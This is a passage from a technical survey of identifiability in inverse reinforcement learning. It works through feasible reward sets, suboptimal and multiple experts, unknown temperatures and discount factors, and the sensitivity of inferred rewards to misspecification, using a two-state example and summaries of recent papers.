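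The equation has a solution for every policy, so one expert's behaviour can never contradict the assumed values, although it can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust call assuming these values "far from innocuous" for this reason.

Assuming a false reward for the reference action harms forecasts for only some new environments. Suppose the observer sets this reward to zero, but it is really y(s). The recovered reward is then r − Dw, where w(s) is the discounted total of y from starting in s and always taking the reference action. If y is the same in every state, w is constant and the mistake is harmless. Otherwise, consider a new environment with the same discount factor and the same transitions for the reference action. The forecast is correct in every state if and only if the new transitions T'_a of every other action satisfy T'_a w = T_a w,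 meaning that the expected value of w at the next state is unchanged.

In the two-state example with staying as the reference action, w is 2 ln 6 in state 1 and 2 ln 36 in state 2. The probability that going leads to each state differs between the two environments, which is why setting the reward for staying to zero gave a poor forecast.

A wrong restriction can lead an economist to predict too few garage visits after the car owner moves to the coast. Suppose the economist sets the reward for a garage visit to zero, although repairing a broken-down car costs more than servicing a worn one. To make up for the missing repair cost, the recovered reward for driving a worn car is lowered in proportion to the inland risk of a breakdown. That risk is higher on the coast, but the recovered reward still reflects the inland risk, so it makes driving a worn car look too attractive there.

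Sometimes the observer has a good reason for the assumed value. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The reference action is to stop for good, with a reward of zero. This assumption is plausible if stopping is worth the same after any episode, but less so if readers regret stopping at a cliffhanger.

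An observer can test the assumption by using a second expert. In the two-state example, the policies from both environments imply that staying is worth ln 6 more in state 2 than in state 1, so an observer who had set both rewards to zero would discover the error.

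## Experts who are exactly optimal, or suboptimal by a known amount

The rank conditions rely on experts who choose with some randomness, because the observer can turn their choice probabilities into equations for the reward. An expert who always takes the best action gives only inequalities. Several such experts can narrow the set of possible rewards, but except in special cases they cannot identify a single reward, even up to a constant.

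### From equations to inequalities

Suppose the expert is exactly optimal and has the value function v. Write ζ(s,a) = v(s) − Q(s,a) for what the expert would lose by taking action a once and behaving optimally afterwards. This penalty is never negative, and it is zero for every action the expert takes. Putting in the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r = Dv − ζ

Conversely, take any function v and any non-negative penalty ζ that is zero on the expert's actions, and let the reward be Dv − ζ. The Dv part contributes the same total, v(s), to every plan that starts in state s, so a plan's total reward is v(s) minus its discounted penalties. The expert's plan has no penalties, so it is optimal.

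*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) credits this description of the feasible reward set to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the version for a fixed number of periods, with separate values and penalties for each period. Its printed formula mistakenly adds the next period's expected value instead of subtracting it. The paper also notes that if every action the expert avoids has a strictly positive penalty, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

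For an entropy-regularised expert, the equation was r = Dv + λ log π, where −λ log π took the place of ζ and the observer could compute it from the policy. For an exactly optimal expert, the observer knows only that ζ is zero for the actions taken and non-negative for the rest. If a car owner always takes the best action, the observer has three unknown values and three unknown penalties, for a total of six unknowns and six rewards. The policy excludes some reward functions, but the feasible set still has all six dimensions.

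The zero reward is always in this set, with v and ζ both zero. The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because doubling the reward doubles the values and the penalties without changing the best actions.

If the reward depends only on the state, the penalties drop out of the description. Let T_π be the matrix whose row for each state gives the transition probabilities under the expert's action there. Ng and Russell's condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is that, for every action a,

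(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The inverse matrix times r is the expert's value function, so the condition requires the expert's action to lead to the highest expected value in the next period.

In the two-state example, an exactly optimal expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, in both environments. Ng and Russell's condition then reduces to r(2) ≥ r(1) in each environment. A reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 therefore fits both experts perfectly, although the true reward depends on the action. By contrast, the behaviour of an entropy-regularised expert in environment 1 alone ruled out every state-only reward.

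The mistake matters if going becomes less reliable, for example if it succeeds only a quarter of the time. Under the state-only reward, the expert would still stay in state 2, but under the true reward the expert would go, because going gives more immediate reward and now carries little risk of ending up in state 1.

### Why more experts do not give exact recovery

A second exactly optimal expert can still exclude some rewards. For example, suppose staying earns 0.4 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and going earns nothing. In environment 1, the observed policy is optimal for this reward. In environment 2, where going from state 1 often fails, an expert with this reward would stay in state 1. The second expert does not, which rules this reward out.

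But no finite number of experts can exclude every wrong reward if each expert's policy is uniquely optimal. Let δ be the smallest penalty for any action that an expert avoids, over all experts and states. Since there are finitely many penalties and all are positive, δ is positive too. Now change each entry of the reward by at most η. For an expert with discount factor γ, the value of the observed policy changes by at most η/(1 − γ) in any state. The value of deviating once changes by at most the same amount, since it consists of one immediate reward and a discounted later value. Each penalty therefore changes by at most 2η/(1 − γ). If

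η < (1 − γ)δ/2

for every expert, all the penalties stay positive, and every expert's policy remains uniquely optimal.

So the feasible set contains a small box around the true reward, with one dimension for each state-action pair. In the two-state example, δ is 0.216, the penalty for going from state 2 in environment 2. We can change all four rewards independently by up to 0.05 without changing either expert's behaviour, even though these environments satisfy the rank condition.

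Adding a constant to the reward or changing its scale makes no difference to an exactly optimal expert, but these changes account for only two of the box's four dimensions here, and two of its six in the car example. The impossibility comes from the strict inequalities, which still hold after small changes in the reward, not from using too few environments.

An equation arises only when an expert is indifferent. If the observer knows that two actions are both optimal in some state, then both penalties are zero and the two Q values are equal. In the two-state example, this happens in state 2 if going succeeds with probability of about 0.288. An expert seen taking both actions there would show that

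r(2,go) − r(2,stay) = 0.224 × (r(2,stay) − r(1,go))

For a fixed list of environments, such ties are coincidences, because the set of rewards that produce them has zero volume. An observer who chooses the environments can instead approximate the reward by searching for points where behaviour switches.

How much of the reward can be identified therefore changes abruptly at a temperature of zero. But with finite data the change is gradual, because an expert with a low temperature rarely takes inferior actions.

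### What an imperfect expert adds

An expert who makes mistakes can show something about the actions that an optimal expert avoids. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing teams, which have records of test drivers and newcomers as well as professionals. They assume that all the experts act in the same environment, that one is exactly optimal, and that the observer knows an upper bound ξ on how much value each of the others loses from any starting state.

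We can write this loss in terms of the penalties. Since Dv contributes the same total to every plan, an imperfect expert loses exactly the discounted sum of the penalties for the actions taken. The bound therefore requires

E[ Σ_t γ^t ζ(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ξ

from every starting state, where the expectation follows the imperfect expert's policy. This is a linear constraint on ζ.

In environment 1 of the two-state example, suppose a second expert always goes. Going is optimal in state 1, so starting from state 2 this expert incurs the penalty ζ(2,go) every other period. The total loss is 4/3 of that penalty. An observer who knows that the loss is at most 0.8 can infer that the penalty is at most 0.6. The true loss is 0.727 and the true penalty is 0.545.

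This is useful for some forecasts. Suppose someone offers the optimal expert a bonus, in the same units as the reward, for going from state 2. The expert will go once the bonus exceeds the penalty. An observer who has seen only the optimal expert cannot tell what bonus would be enough, but the second expert's record shows that any bonus above 0.6 is enough.

The bound on the second expert's loss gives no information if that expert behaves exactly like the first, or if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bound is at least 1/(1 − γ), because no expert can lose more than that. A mistake that the second expert rarely makes adds little to the loss, so its penalty could still be large. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible set is at least as hard with the additional experts as without them. It can be much harder when those experts rarely take some of their actions.

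They conclude that imperfect experts can shrink the feasible set significantly. The set does shrink, but an upper bound on loss limits only the scale of the reward. If a reward violates a positive bound, multiplying it by a small enough positive number makes it satisfy the bound without changing the optimal behaviour in any environment. The bound therefore helps with the bonus, which has known units, but doesn't help predict how an exactly optimal expert will respond to new transition probabilities.

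Knowing the losses exactly would be much more informative. An expert who always stays loses ln 5 when starting from state 1, which gives ζ(1,stay) = ½ ln 5. The loss of the expert who always goes gives ζ(2,go). With both penalties, the observer knows the reward up to potential shaping, as if the optimal expert had been entropy-regularised. The observer could then complete the recovery with the same information from a second environment that satisfies the rank condition.

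### Doing without an optimal expert

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require no optimal expert. Each expert k has a declared bound ε_k on its loss, measured per period and averaged over starting states. For each expert, they take the set of rewards under which this loss is at most ε_k, then intersect the sets. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs.

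A linear program can search the intersection. A reward r belongs to it if some function v satisfies Dv ≥ r and, for each expert k, (1 − γ) times the average of v over starting states exceeds the expert's average reward per period by at most ε_k. The same v works for every expert because they share an environment.

The main assumption is that the declared bounds hold for every reward the observer hopes to recover. An additional expert then never excludes a target reward, and it shrinks the set of remaining rewards if and only if some reward in the set gives that expert a loss above the declared bound. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition based on coverage. For example, if earlier experts visited 100 state-action pairs and a new one spends half of its discounted time on other pairs, a declared bound below 0.005 guarantees that the set shrinks. This threshold is small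 partly because the rewards sum to one, which makes the average reward small too.

Two theorems bound the gap of an unobserved optimal policy, where the gap is the policy's largest loss under any reward still in the set.

The first theorem bounds the gap using the share of discounted time that each policy spends on each state-action pair. The gap is at most the distance between the optimal policy's shares and those of some mixture of the experts, plus the average of the experts' declared suboptimality bounds, weighted as in that mixture. This bound is useful if the experts together behave almost optimally.

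The second theorem allows every expert to be far from optimal. Suppose the optimal policy has a loss δt > δ under some reward r̃. The theorem requires a reference reward r', under which the policy is optimal, and an expert whose loss under r' is within δ of the declared bound. It also requires the optimal policy's advantage over this expert to be larger under r̃ than under r'. The expert's loss under r̃ is then more than δt plus its loss under r'. Since δt > δ, this loss exceeds the declared bound, which rules out r̃. If these requirements are met for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ.

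These guarantees cannot be exact if every declared bound is positive. Mixing any reward with the constant reward, with weight c on the first and 1 − c on the constant, gives a reward that satisfies the normalisation and has the same optimal policies, but shrinks every loss by the factor c. For a small enough c, all the bounds hold. The set therefore contains a scaled-down version of every reward, including rewards under which the unobserved policy is bad. A gap of zero requires a declared bound of zero, and hence an optimal expert, unless the unobserved policy is optimal under every reward. Kim and colleagues nonetheless describe their conditions as allowing exact recovery under sufficient coverage.

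Experts of this kind can identify the reward at best up to potential shaping, however many there are and whatever their skills. Shaping changes the return of every policy in the shared environment by the same amount, so it changes no expert's loss.

### How well the method works

To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues have the linear program maximise the difference in return between the average expert and a baseline policy known to be much worse. This avoids constant and nearly constant rewards, under which the experts outperform the baseline by little or nothing. If the observer knows by how much one expert outperforms another, adding that difference as a constraint also excludes these rewards.

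They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent between squares. In one test, the first expert knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal expert who knew all 20. In the other test, each expert knew one portal that no other expert knew. Every expert supplied 100 runs of 40 steps, with a declared bound of 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, for this method and for a maximum-entropy method.

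| Experts | Method | Loss with 1 expert | Loss with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because no expert there is close to optimal. The maximum-entropy method gives high rewards to whatever the experts do often, including their shared mistakes. However, a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, so the low losses are good evidence only in combination with a selection rule that avoids such rewards.

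A second experiment avoids this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five experts called one tool correctly and the others incorrectly. Kim and colleagues measured how often the model scored the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one. A constant reward would achieve 0.5. The feasible-set method achieved 0.637 with one expert and 0.752 with five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323. Neither experiment tested whether the learned reward transfers to new dynamics.

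### When the declared bound is wrong

A bound that is too large is safe but less informative, while one that is too small can exclude the true reward. For example, if the observer declares a bound of 0.3 for the expert who always goes in environment 1 and loses 0.727, the observer concludes that the penalty for going from state 2 is at most 0.225. Under every remaining reward, the optimal expert would go if offered a bonus of 0.4, but the expert actually stays because the true penalty is 0.545.

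The demonstrations would not reveal this error, because the feasible set is never empty, however unrealistic the bounds are. It always contains the zero reward in the setting of Poiani and colleagues, and the constant reward in the setting of Kim and colleagues.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Validation can help if it uses evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as the expert's response to an actual bonus. Finding a reward that satisfies all the constraints is not evidence that the bounds are right.

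### Choosing from what remains

Many methods return some reward from the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this a best-case approach, since it works if the chosen reward happens to be the true one. They propose averaging over the set instead. Because the set is unbounded, they first limit the values and penalties, which treats all deterministic policies equally. They show that the more obvious limit, keeping each reward between −1 and 1, favours some expert policies over others.

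In the average, positive and negative values cancel, which removes Dv, and every action the expert avoids has the same penalty. After rescaling, the average reward in each state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. In a state the expert never visits, the average reward for each action is 1 divided by the number of actions. For an entropy-regularised expert, the average is the log-policy reward, up to scale.

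This choice is neutral between policies, but the resulting reward mostly fails to transfer to new environments. If the expert has visited every state, an agent can earn the maximum reward in any new environment by copying the expert's old policy. In the two-state example, the average reward therefore predicts that the expert will stay in state 2 even when going succeeds only a quarter of the time, which is the same mistake as before. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the method tends to replay the expert's actions.

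A more cautious approach is to minimise the largest possible error. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a version of which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*. The observer first specifies what the reward will be used for and how to measure the loss from a bad decision, then chooses the decision whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest.

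For the bonus, a true bound of 0.8 places the expert's switching point between 0 and 0.6. The robust estimate is 0.3, with an error of at most 0.3 and an actual error of 0.245. Choosing an arbitrary reward from the set could have given an error of nearly 0.6.

The robust decision may not be optimal under any feasible reward. Suppose a single decision has three possible actions and there are two feasible rewards. The actions earn 1, 0 and 0.5 under one reward, and 0, 1 and 0.5 under the other. The third action is robust because it always earns 0.5 less than the best action, while either of the others could earn 1 less. But neither reward makes the third action best, and no weighted average of the two makes it strictly best. An observer who wants a reward that makes the robust decision optimal therefore has to choose one from outside the feasible set.

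Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return over the feasible set and reports their midpoint. In their illustration, a simulated person named Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and the observer has one demonstration and five comparisons. The feasible differences range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could give an error of up to 1.64. The true difference is 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the observer cannot tell from this evidence which policy Alice prefers.

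The observer can reduce the worst-case error by collecting more evidence or by making a stricter assumption about the expert. Assuming that a driver is exactly optimal, for instance, leaves fewer feasible rewards than assuming that the driver is nearly optimal. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the stricter assumption reduces the error the observer can calculate, but causes a larger unknown error if it is false.

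## Unknown or wrong assumptions about how experts choose

The results for several experts assume that the observer knows the form of randomness in the experts' choices, their temperatures and their discount factors. They also assume that the experts believe the same transition probabilities as the observer and all pursue the same reward. Real experts probably violate all five assumptions to some degree. Some violations change the inferred reward only a little and others change it a great deal, and the observer cannot always detect them from the experts' behaviour.

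### Which forms of randomness are enough

Entropy is only one way to model an expert who randomises. Suppose that in each state the expert picks the probabilities m(a) that maximise Σ_a m(a)Q(s,a) − h(m), where h is a strictly convex function called a regulariser. Taking h(m) = λ Σ_a m(a) log m(a) gives the entropy-regularised expert. For other regularisers, write h_a for the derivative of h with respect to m(a). If the expert takes every action with positive probability, then

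Q(s,a) − Q(s,a') = h_a(π) − h_a'(π)

An observer who knows h can compute the right-hand side, so the policy again determines the reward up to potential shaping. The shaping subspace depends only on the environment, so the rank condition for several experts stays the same.

The equation can fail when an action has probability zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by requiring the regulariser's gradient to grow without bound as any probability approaches zero, a condition their later work calls steepness. Entropy satisfies it because the derivative of m log m tends to minus infinity as m approaches zero. The sum of squares does not, and neither does the sparse Tsallis entropy, which gives poor actions a probability of exactly zero.

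They illustrate the difference with a single state and two actions that earn 0 and 2. With entropy as the regulariser and a temperature of 1, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.88, from which the observer can recover the gap of 2. With half the sum of squares as the regulariser, the expert always takes the better action when the gap is at least 1, so the observer learns only that the gap is in that range. A gap of 0.4 would have led to a probability of 0.7, from which the observer could recover the gap exactly. A regulariser that is not steep therefore still works for experts whose preferences are weak enough that they take every action.

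A hidden constraint can also mislead the observer. In another of their examples, the entropy-regularised expert cannot take the better action more than three quarters of the time, so it takes it exactly that often. An observer who does not know about the limit infers a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, instead of the true gap of 2.

The observer may also assume the wrong form of randomness. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), like the entropy-regularised expert, but computes Q as if all later choices will be exactly optimal. In the two-state example, this expert chooses to leave state 1 with probability 0.69 in environment 1 and 0.62 in environment 2. An observer who assumes the expert is entropy-regularised finds a reward that fits both policies perfectly, in which staying earns 1.72 more in state 2 than in state 1. The true difference is ln 6, or 1.79.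 The error is small here, but the observer cannot detect it from the two policies.

### Unknown temperatures

An entropy-regularised policy depends on the reward and the temperature only through r/λ. If all experts share a temperature but the observer assumes the wrong value, the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Villin and colleagues therefore treat an expert with an unexpected temperature as one with a rescaled reward. The mistake does not affect forecasts for new environments if the temperature stays the same, but it does affect forecasts of the effect of adding a bonus of known size. If the true temperature is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards are half their true size, so the bonus looks twice as large relative to them as it should.

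Now suppose that two experts in different environments have different temperatures λ₁ and λ₂, and the observer knows neither. Let r' be any reward that fits both policies, at temperatures aλ₁ and bλ₂ for some positive a and b. The first expert's policy gives log π₁ = (r − D₁v₁)/λ₁. A reward that fits this policy at temperature aλ₁ equals aλ₁ log π₁ plus an element of U₁, so it lies in ar + U₁. For the same reason, r' lies in br + U₂. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that

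(a − b)r ∈ U₁ + U₂

where U₁ + U₂ contains every sum of an element of U₁ and an element of U₂. If r lies outside U₁ + U₂, then a must equal b, and the observer knows the ratio of the temperatures exactly. In that case r' − ar lies in U₁ ∩ U₂, so if the environments satisfy the rank condition, the observer also knows the reward up to scale and a constant.

If r lies in U₁ + U₂, the temperature ratio could be any positive number. In that case r = x₁ + x₂ for some x₁ in U₁ and x₂ in U₂, and for any positive a and b, the reward bx₁ + ax₂ fits the first expert at temperature aλ₁ and the second at bλ₂. The observer can therefore find the ratio if and only if r lies outside U₁ + U₂. Under the rank condition, U₁ + U₂ has 2|S| − 1 dimensions out of |S||A|, so a reward chosen at random almost always lies outside it.

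In the two-state example, U₁ + U₂ consists of the reward functions for which the two rewards for going add up to the same total as the two for staying. The true totals differ by ln(35/27), so the observer can find the ratio of the experts' temperatures. For each expert, the logarithm of the product of the odds of going rather than staying in the two states, times the expert's temperature, equals ln(35/27). If the second expert's temperature were 2 instead of 1, the product in environment 2 would be 1.139 instead of 1.296. Its logarithm would be half as large, so the observer could infer that the second expert's temperature was twice the first's.

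Two experts in the same environment are enough to identify the ratio whenever r lies outside their common shaping subspace. However, the second expert adds no information about the reward, just as when the temperatures are known.

There is an important class of rewards for which the method fails. If two experts differ only in their discount factors, then for any function w of the state

γ₂D₁w − γ₁D₂w = (γ₂ − γ₁)w

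so every reward that depends only on the state lies in U₁ + U₂. An observer who doesn't know the form of the reward cannot tell in this case whether the second expert is more erratic than the first or has a different attitude to the actions themselves. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state removes the ambiguity when the environments satisfy the rank condition, because the alternative rewards bx₁ + ax₂ then depend on the action unless a equals b.

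### Testing for a shared reward

If the environments satisfy the rank condition and the observer knows the temperatures, the policies of two experts who share a reward must satisfy |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 restrictions. This gives 201 restrictions for 100 states and four actions, but only one for any number of states when there are two actions.

In the two-state example, the only restriction is that the product of the odds must be the same for both experts. If the observer doesn't know the ratio of the temperatures, they must use this restriction to find it. Only a weak test then remains, which is whether the logarithms of the two products have the same sign.

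A failed test shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Passing is weak evidence that the experts share a reward, because experts with different rewards can also pass. If the second expert's reward is r + d, they pass exactly when d lies in U₁ + U₂. Suppose the second expert in the two-state example gets ln 6 more reward per period in state 2 than the first does, whatever the action. Staying then earns ln 6 more in state 2 than in state 1 for the first expert, and 2 ln 6 more for the second. Both products are still 35/27, so the experts pass. Up to an added constant, the only reward that fits both policies is the first expert's reward plus the following changes.

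| | stay in 1 | go in 1 | stay in 2 | go in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0 | ln 6 | −ln 6 | −2 ln 6 |

Under this reward, staying earns the same in both states, so the observer would conclude that neither expert prefers staying in state 2. In fact both do, and the second expert's preference is strong. The second expert keeps trying to reach state 2 even though going often fails. An observer who assumes that the experts share a reward can explain this only by supposing that they enjoy going from state 1 for its own sake.

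A third expert makes the test much stronger. The first two experts determine a reward, and that reward predicts the third expert's whole policy, which adds |S|(|A| − 1) restrictions. In the two-state example, the number of restrictions rises from one to three.

### Unknown discount factors

For any discount factor, some reward explains a single expert's policy, so to identify the discount factor, economists look for circumstances that affect future rewards but not current ones. For example, a car warranty that is about to expire affects what a breakdown will cost the owner next month, but not the convenience of driving this month. Only an owner who cares about the future would react to the expiry date.

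Magnac and Thesmar showed that a restriction of this kind can identify the discount factor, but they imposed it on a quantity that mixes immediate reward with part of the discounted future value, which makes the restriction hard to judge in practice. Abbring and Daljord instead assume that an action's immediate reward is equal in two states, with the reward of a reference action fixed as before. This gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. It has finitely many solutions but may have more than one. For example, suppose an action brings a gain of 1 next month and a loss of 1 the month after. Its discounted effect is γ − γ², which is 0.16 for both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. The effect is small in the first case because both months are heavily discounted, and in the second because the gain and loss nearly cancel.

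Observing several experts does not guarantee that the true reward can be found when their discount factors are unknown. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward and transition probabilities but have different, unknown discount factors. Their example is intensive-care doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. They show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors for entropy-regularised experts, either no reward fits all the policies, which reveals the mistake, or exactly one reward fits, up to a constant, and it may be false.

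The two-state example shows the second outcome. Take the pair of experts in environment 1 from the section on the rank condition, one with a discount factor of 1/2 and one who ignores the future. Suppose that the observer knows the second expert's discount factor but assumes the value g for the first. The observer then infers that

r(2,stay) − r(1,stay) = ln(15/7) + ((1 − g)/g) ln(14/5)

This is 1.79 at g = 0.5 (the correct value), 2.31 at g = 0.4 and 0.88 at g = 0.9. Each value of g gives a reward that fits both policies perfectly. Adding experts with unknown discount factors in environment 1 would not help, because each one adds only one independent number and one new unknown.

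Yao and colleagues are more optimistic about larger problems. They conclude that both the reward and the discount factors are identifiable in many applications, because in their experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit. Their rewards depend only on the state, which leaves far fewer unknowns than in the example above, so the conclusion may not hold for rewards that also depend on the action.

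Their algorithms search over discount factors and rewards together. For exactly optimal experts, a direct extension of Ng and Russell's method sometimes assigns the same discount factor to experts who behave differently. To avoid this, their algorithm first finds the states where the experts' policies can be told apart, then maximizes the smallest advantage of an expert's action in those states. This selects a plausible combination of reward and discount factors, but not necessarily the true one.

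### Wrong beliefs about the transitions

Experts act on the transition probabilities they believe, so the operator D should use those probabilities. If an expert is wrong about the environment, an observer who uses the true probabilities in D will infer the wrong reward.

In environment 2, going succeeds half the time and the expert knows it. If the observer believes it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the recovered difference in reward between staying in state 2 and staying in state 1 is 2.14 instead of 1.79. At 75 per cent it is 3.18. The test for a shared reward does not detect either mistake, because the observer has the same wrong probability for both states and the values still cancel in the product. The same numbers apply if the observer is right and the expert is wrong. If going succeeds 60 per cent of the time but the expert thinks it succeeds half the time, the observer needs the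 expert's figure to recover the reward.

### How much a small error can matter

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which mistakes an observer of one expert can make and still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly in the expert's environment. An observer who assumes an entropy-regularised expert can be wrong only about the temperature. An observer who assumes an exactly optimal expert may infer a reward that ranks policies incorrectly even when the assumption is true, because rewards with the same optimal policy can rank other policies differently.

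An observer who needs only the right optimal policies can make more mistaken assumptions. Assuming Boltzmann rationality then works for any expert who takes every action with positive probability and the best actions most often. But the observer still needs the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct values for these would at least give a nearly correct ranking.

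A small error in the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards by removing everything that does not affect expected returns, rescaling what remains to length 1, and halving the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. At 0.5, the angle between the two rescaled rewards is 60 degrees. The paper proves that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards holds for all rewards, provided that actions affect the transitions. The same is true if the transition probabilities are wrong.

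The notation of the earlier sections shows where the discount result comes from. Let the expert's discount factor be γ₁ and the observer's γ₂. The true reward is λ log π + D₁v, and the nearest comparable candidate for the observer is λ log π + D₂v. For each action a, these differ by

D₂v − D₁v = (γ₁ − γ₂)T_a v

For a fixed value function v, the error in the rewards is proportional to the error in the discount factor. But v can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the rewards. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 and values that vary by 1,000 between states, the rewards can be off by about 10. An error of that size is serious if the expert's choices reveal preferences of size 1, but unimportant if the preferences are of size 500.

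A small error in the estimated policy can also cause a large error in the inferred reward. For every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, Skalse and Abate find pairs of rewards that lead to almost the same policy but rank policies in almost opposite ways. We can construct such a pair from a reward that is almost entirely potential shaping by adding a very small preference for one plan to get one reward and subtracting it to get the other. Experts with these rewards both choose almost at random, so a slight error in the estimated policy is enough to mistake one for the other.

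These results are worst cases over all rewards, so they show that an observer cannot rule out a large error in advance, but not that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards, or using a less demanding measure of distance, might avoid some of the negative results. The long version of their paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

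Villin and colleagues' guarantees for several experts still hold, with an added error term, if the experts behave in every environment as if they were pursuing the same reward, close to the true one. This covers a demonstrator who slightly misunderstands the task, or whose temperature differs slightly from the assumed one. It generally does not cover experts with a wrong discount factor or false beliefs about the transitions, because the reward that would explain their behaviour changes from one environment to the next.

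### Reward and irrationality

People depart from these models in systematic ways. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about delays that start now. Researchers have built both tendencies into IRL. One might also hope to infer both the reward and the nature of the expert's irrationality from behaviour.

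Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to infer an irrational agent's reward. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so represents all of the person's skills and biases. Any reward is compatible with any observed policy, because the planner may ignore the reward and always produce that policy. An observer who makes no assumption about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

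The usual remedy for this sort of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this favours the wrong answers. Three degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
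- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

A realistic account of human preferences and biases is longer than any of these. Reversing both its planner and its reward gives an explanation of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is consistently bad at getting it.

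Observing more environments rules out some of these explanations. A planner that maximises immediate reward ignores the transitions, so for a fixed reward it predicts the same policy in every environment. The expert in the two-state example goes from state 1 with probability 7/10 in environment 1 and 5/8 in environment 2, which would rule out a randomised version of this planner. But the reversed explanation fits in every environment, because the equation r = λ log π + Dv still holds when r, λ and v all change sign. The rank condition therefore determines the reward only because the observer assumes that λ is positive, meaning that the expert is trying to get more reward rather than less.

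If the observer drops this assumption, the argument about unknown temperatures still works with negative a and b. The observer can then tell whether two experts pursue the reward in the same direction or in opposite directions, but not whether a given expert seeks or avoids it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves a similar result for experts who compare pairs of outcomes. Each expert has an unknown reliability, which is negative if the expert systematically reports the opposite of the truth. The data determine only the product of reliability and reward difference. If overlapping comparisons link the experts, their reliabilities share a common scale. Reversing the signs of the reward and every reliability still leaves the data unchanged, so the observer has to assume that at least one particular expert is honest.

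One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. They acknowledge that the realistic explanation is the shortest in some languages, and they limit their argument to languages that seem reasonable, a term without an agreed definition. Skalse and Abate read the result narrowly, as a statement about learning the reward and the planner at the same time from a single stream of data. They point to Shah and colleagues, who tried in 2019 to learn the two in separate steps and found that this brings significant practical difficulties.

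The observer can in principle learn the planner and the reward in separate steps if it already knows the reward in some tasks. A chess player's reward is winning, so the observer can learn how the player plans from the player's mistakes, then use that knowledge where the reward is unknown. This requires the player to plan the same way in both settings, which behaviour in the second setting cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer has to add normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, but they do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People already seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

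### Experts with different rewards

Experts may also disagree about the reward itself. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each teacher's reward is a noisy version of one underlying reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and independent noise changes each teacher's weights. Each teacher acts optimally for their own weights.

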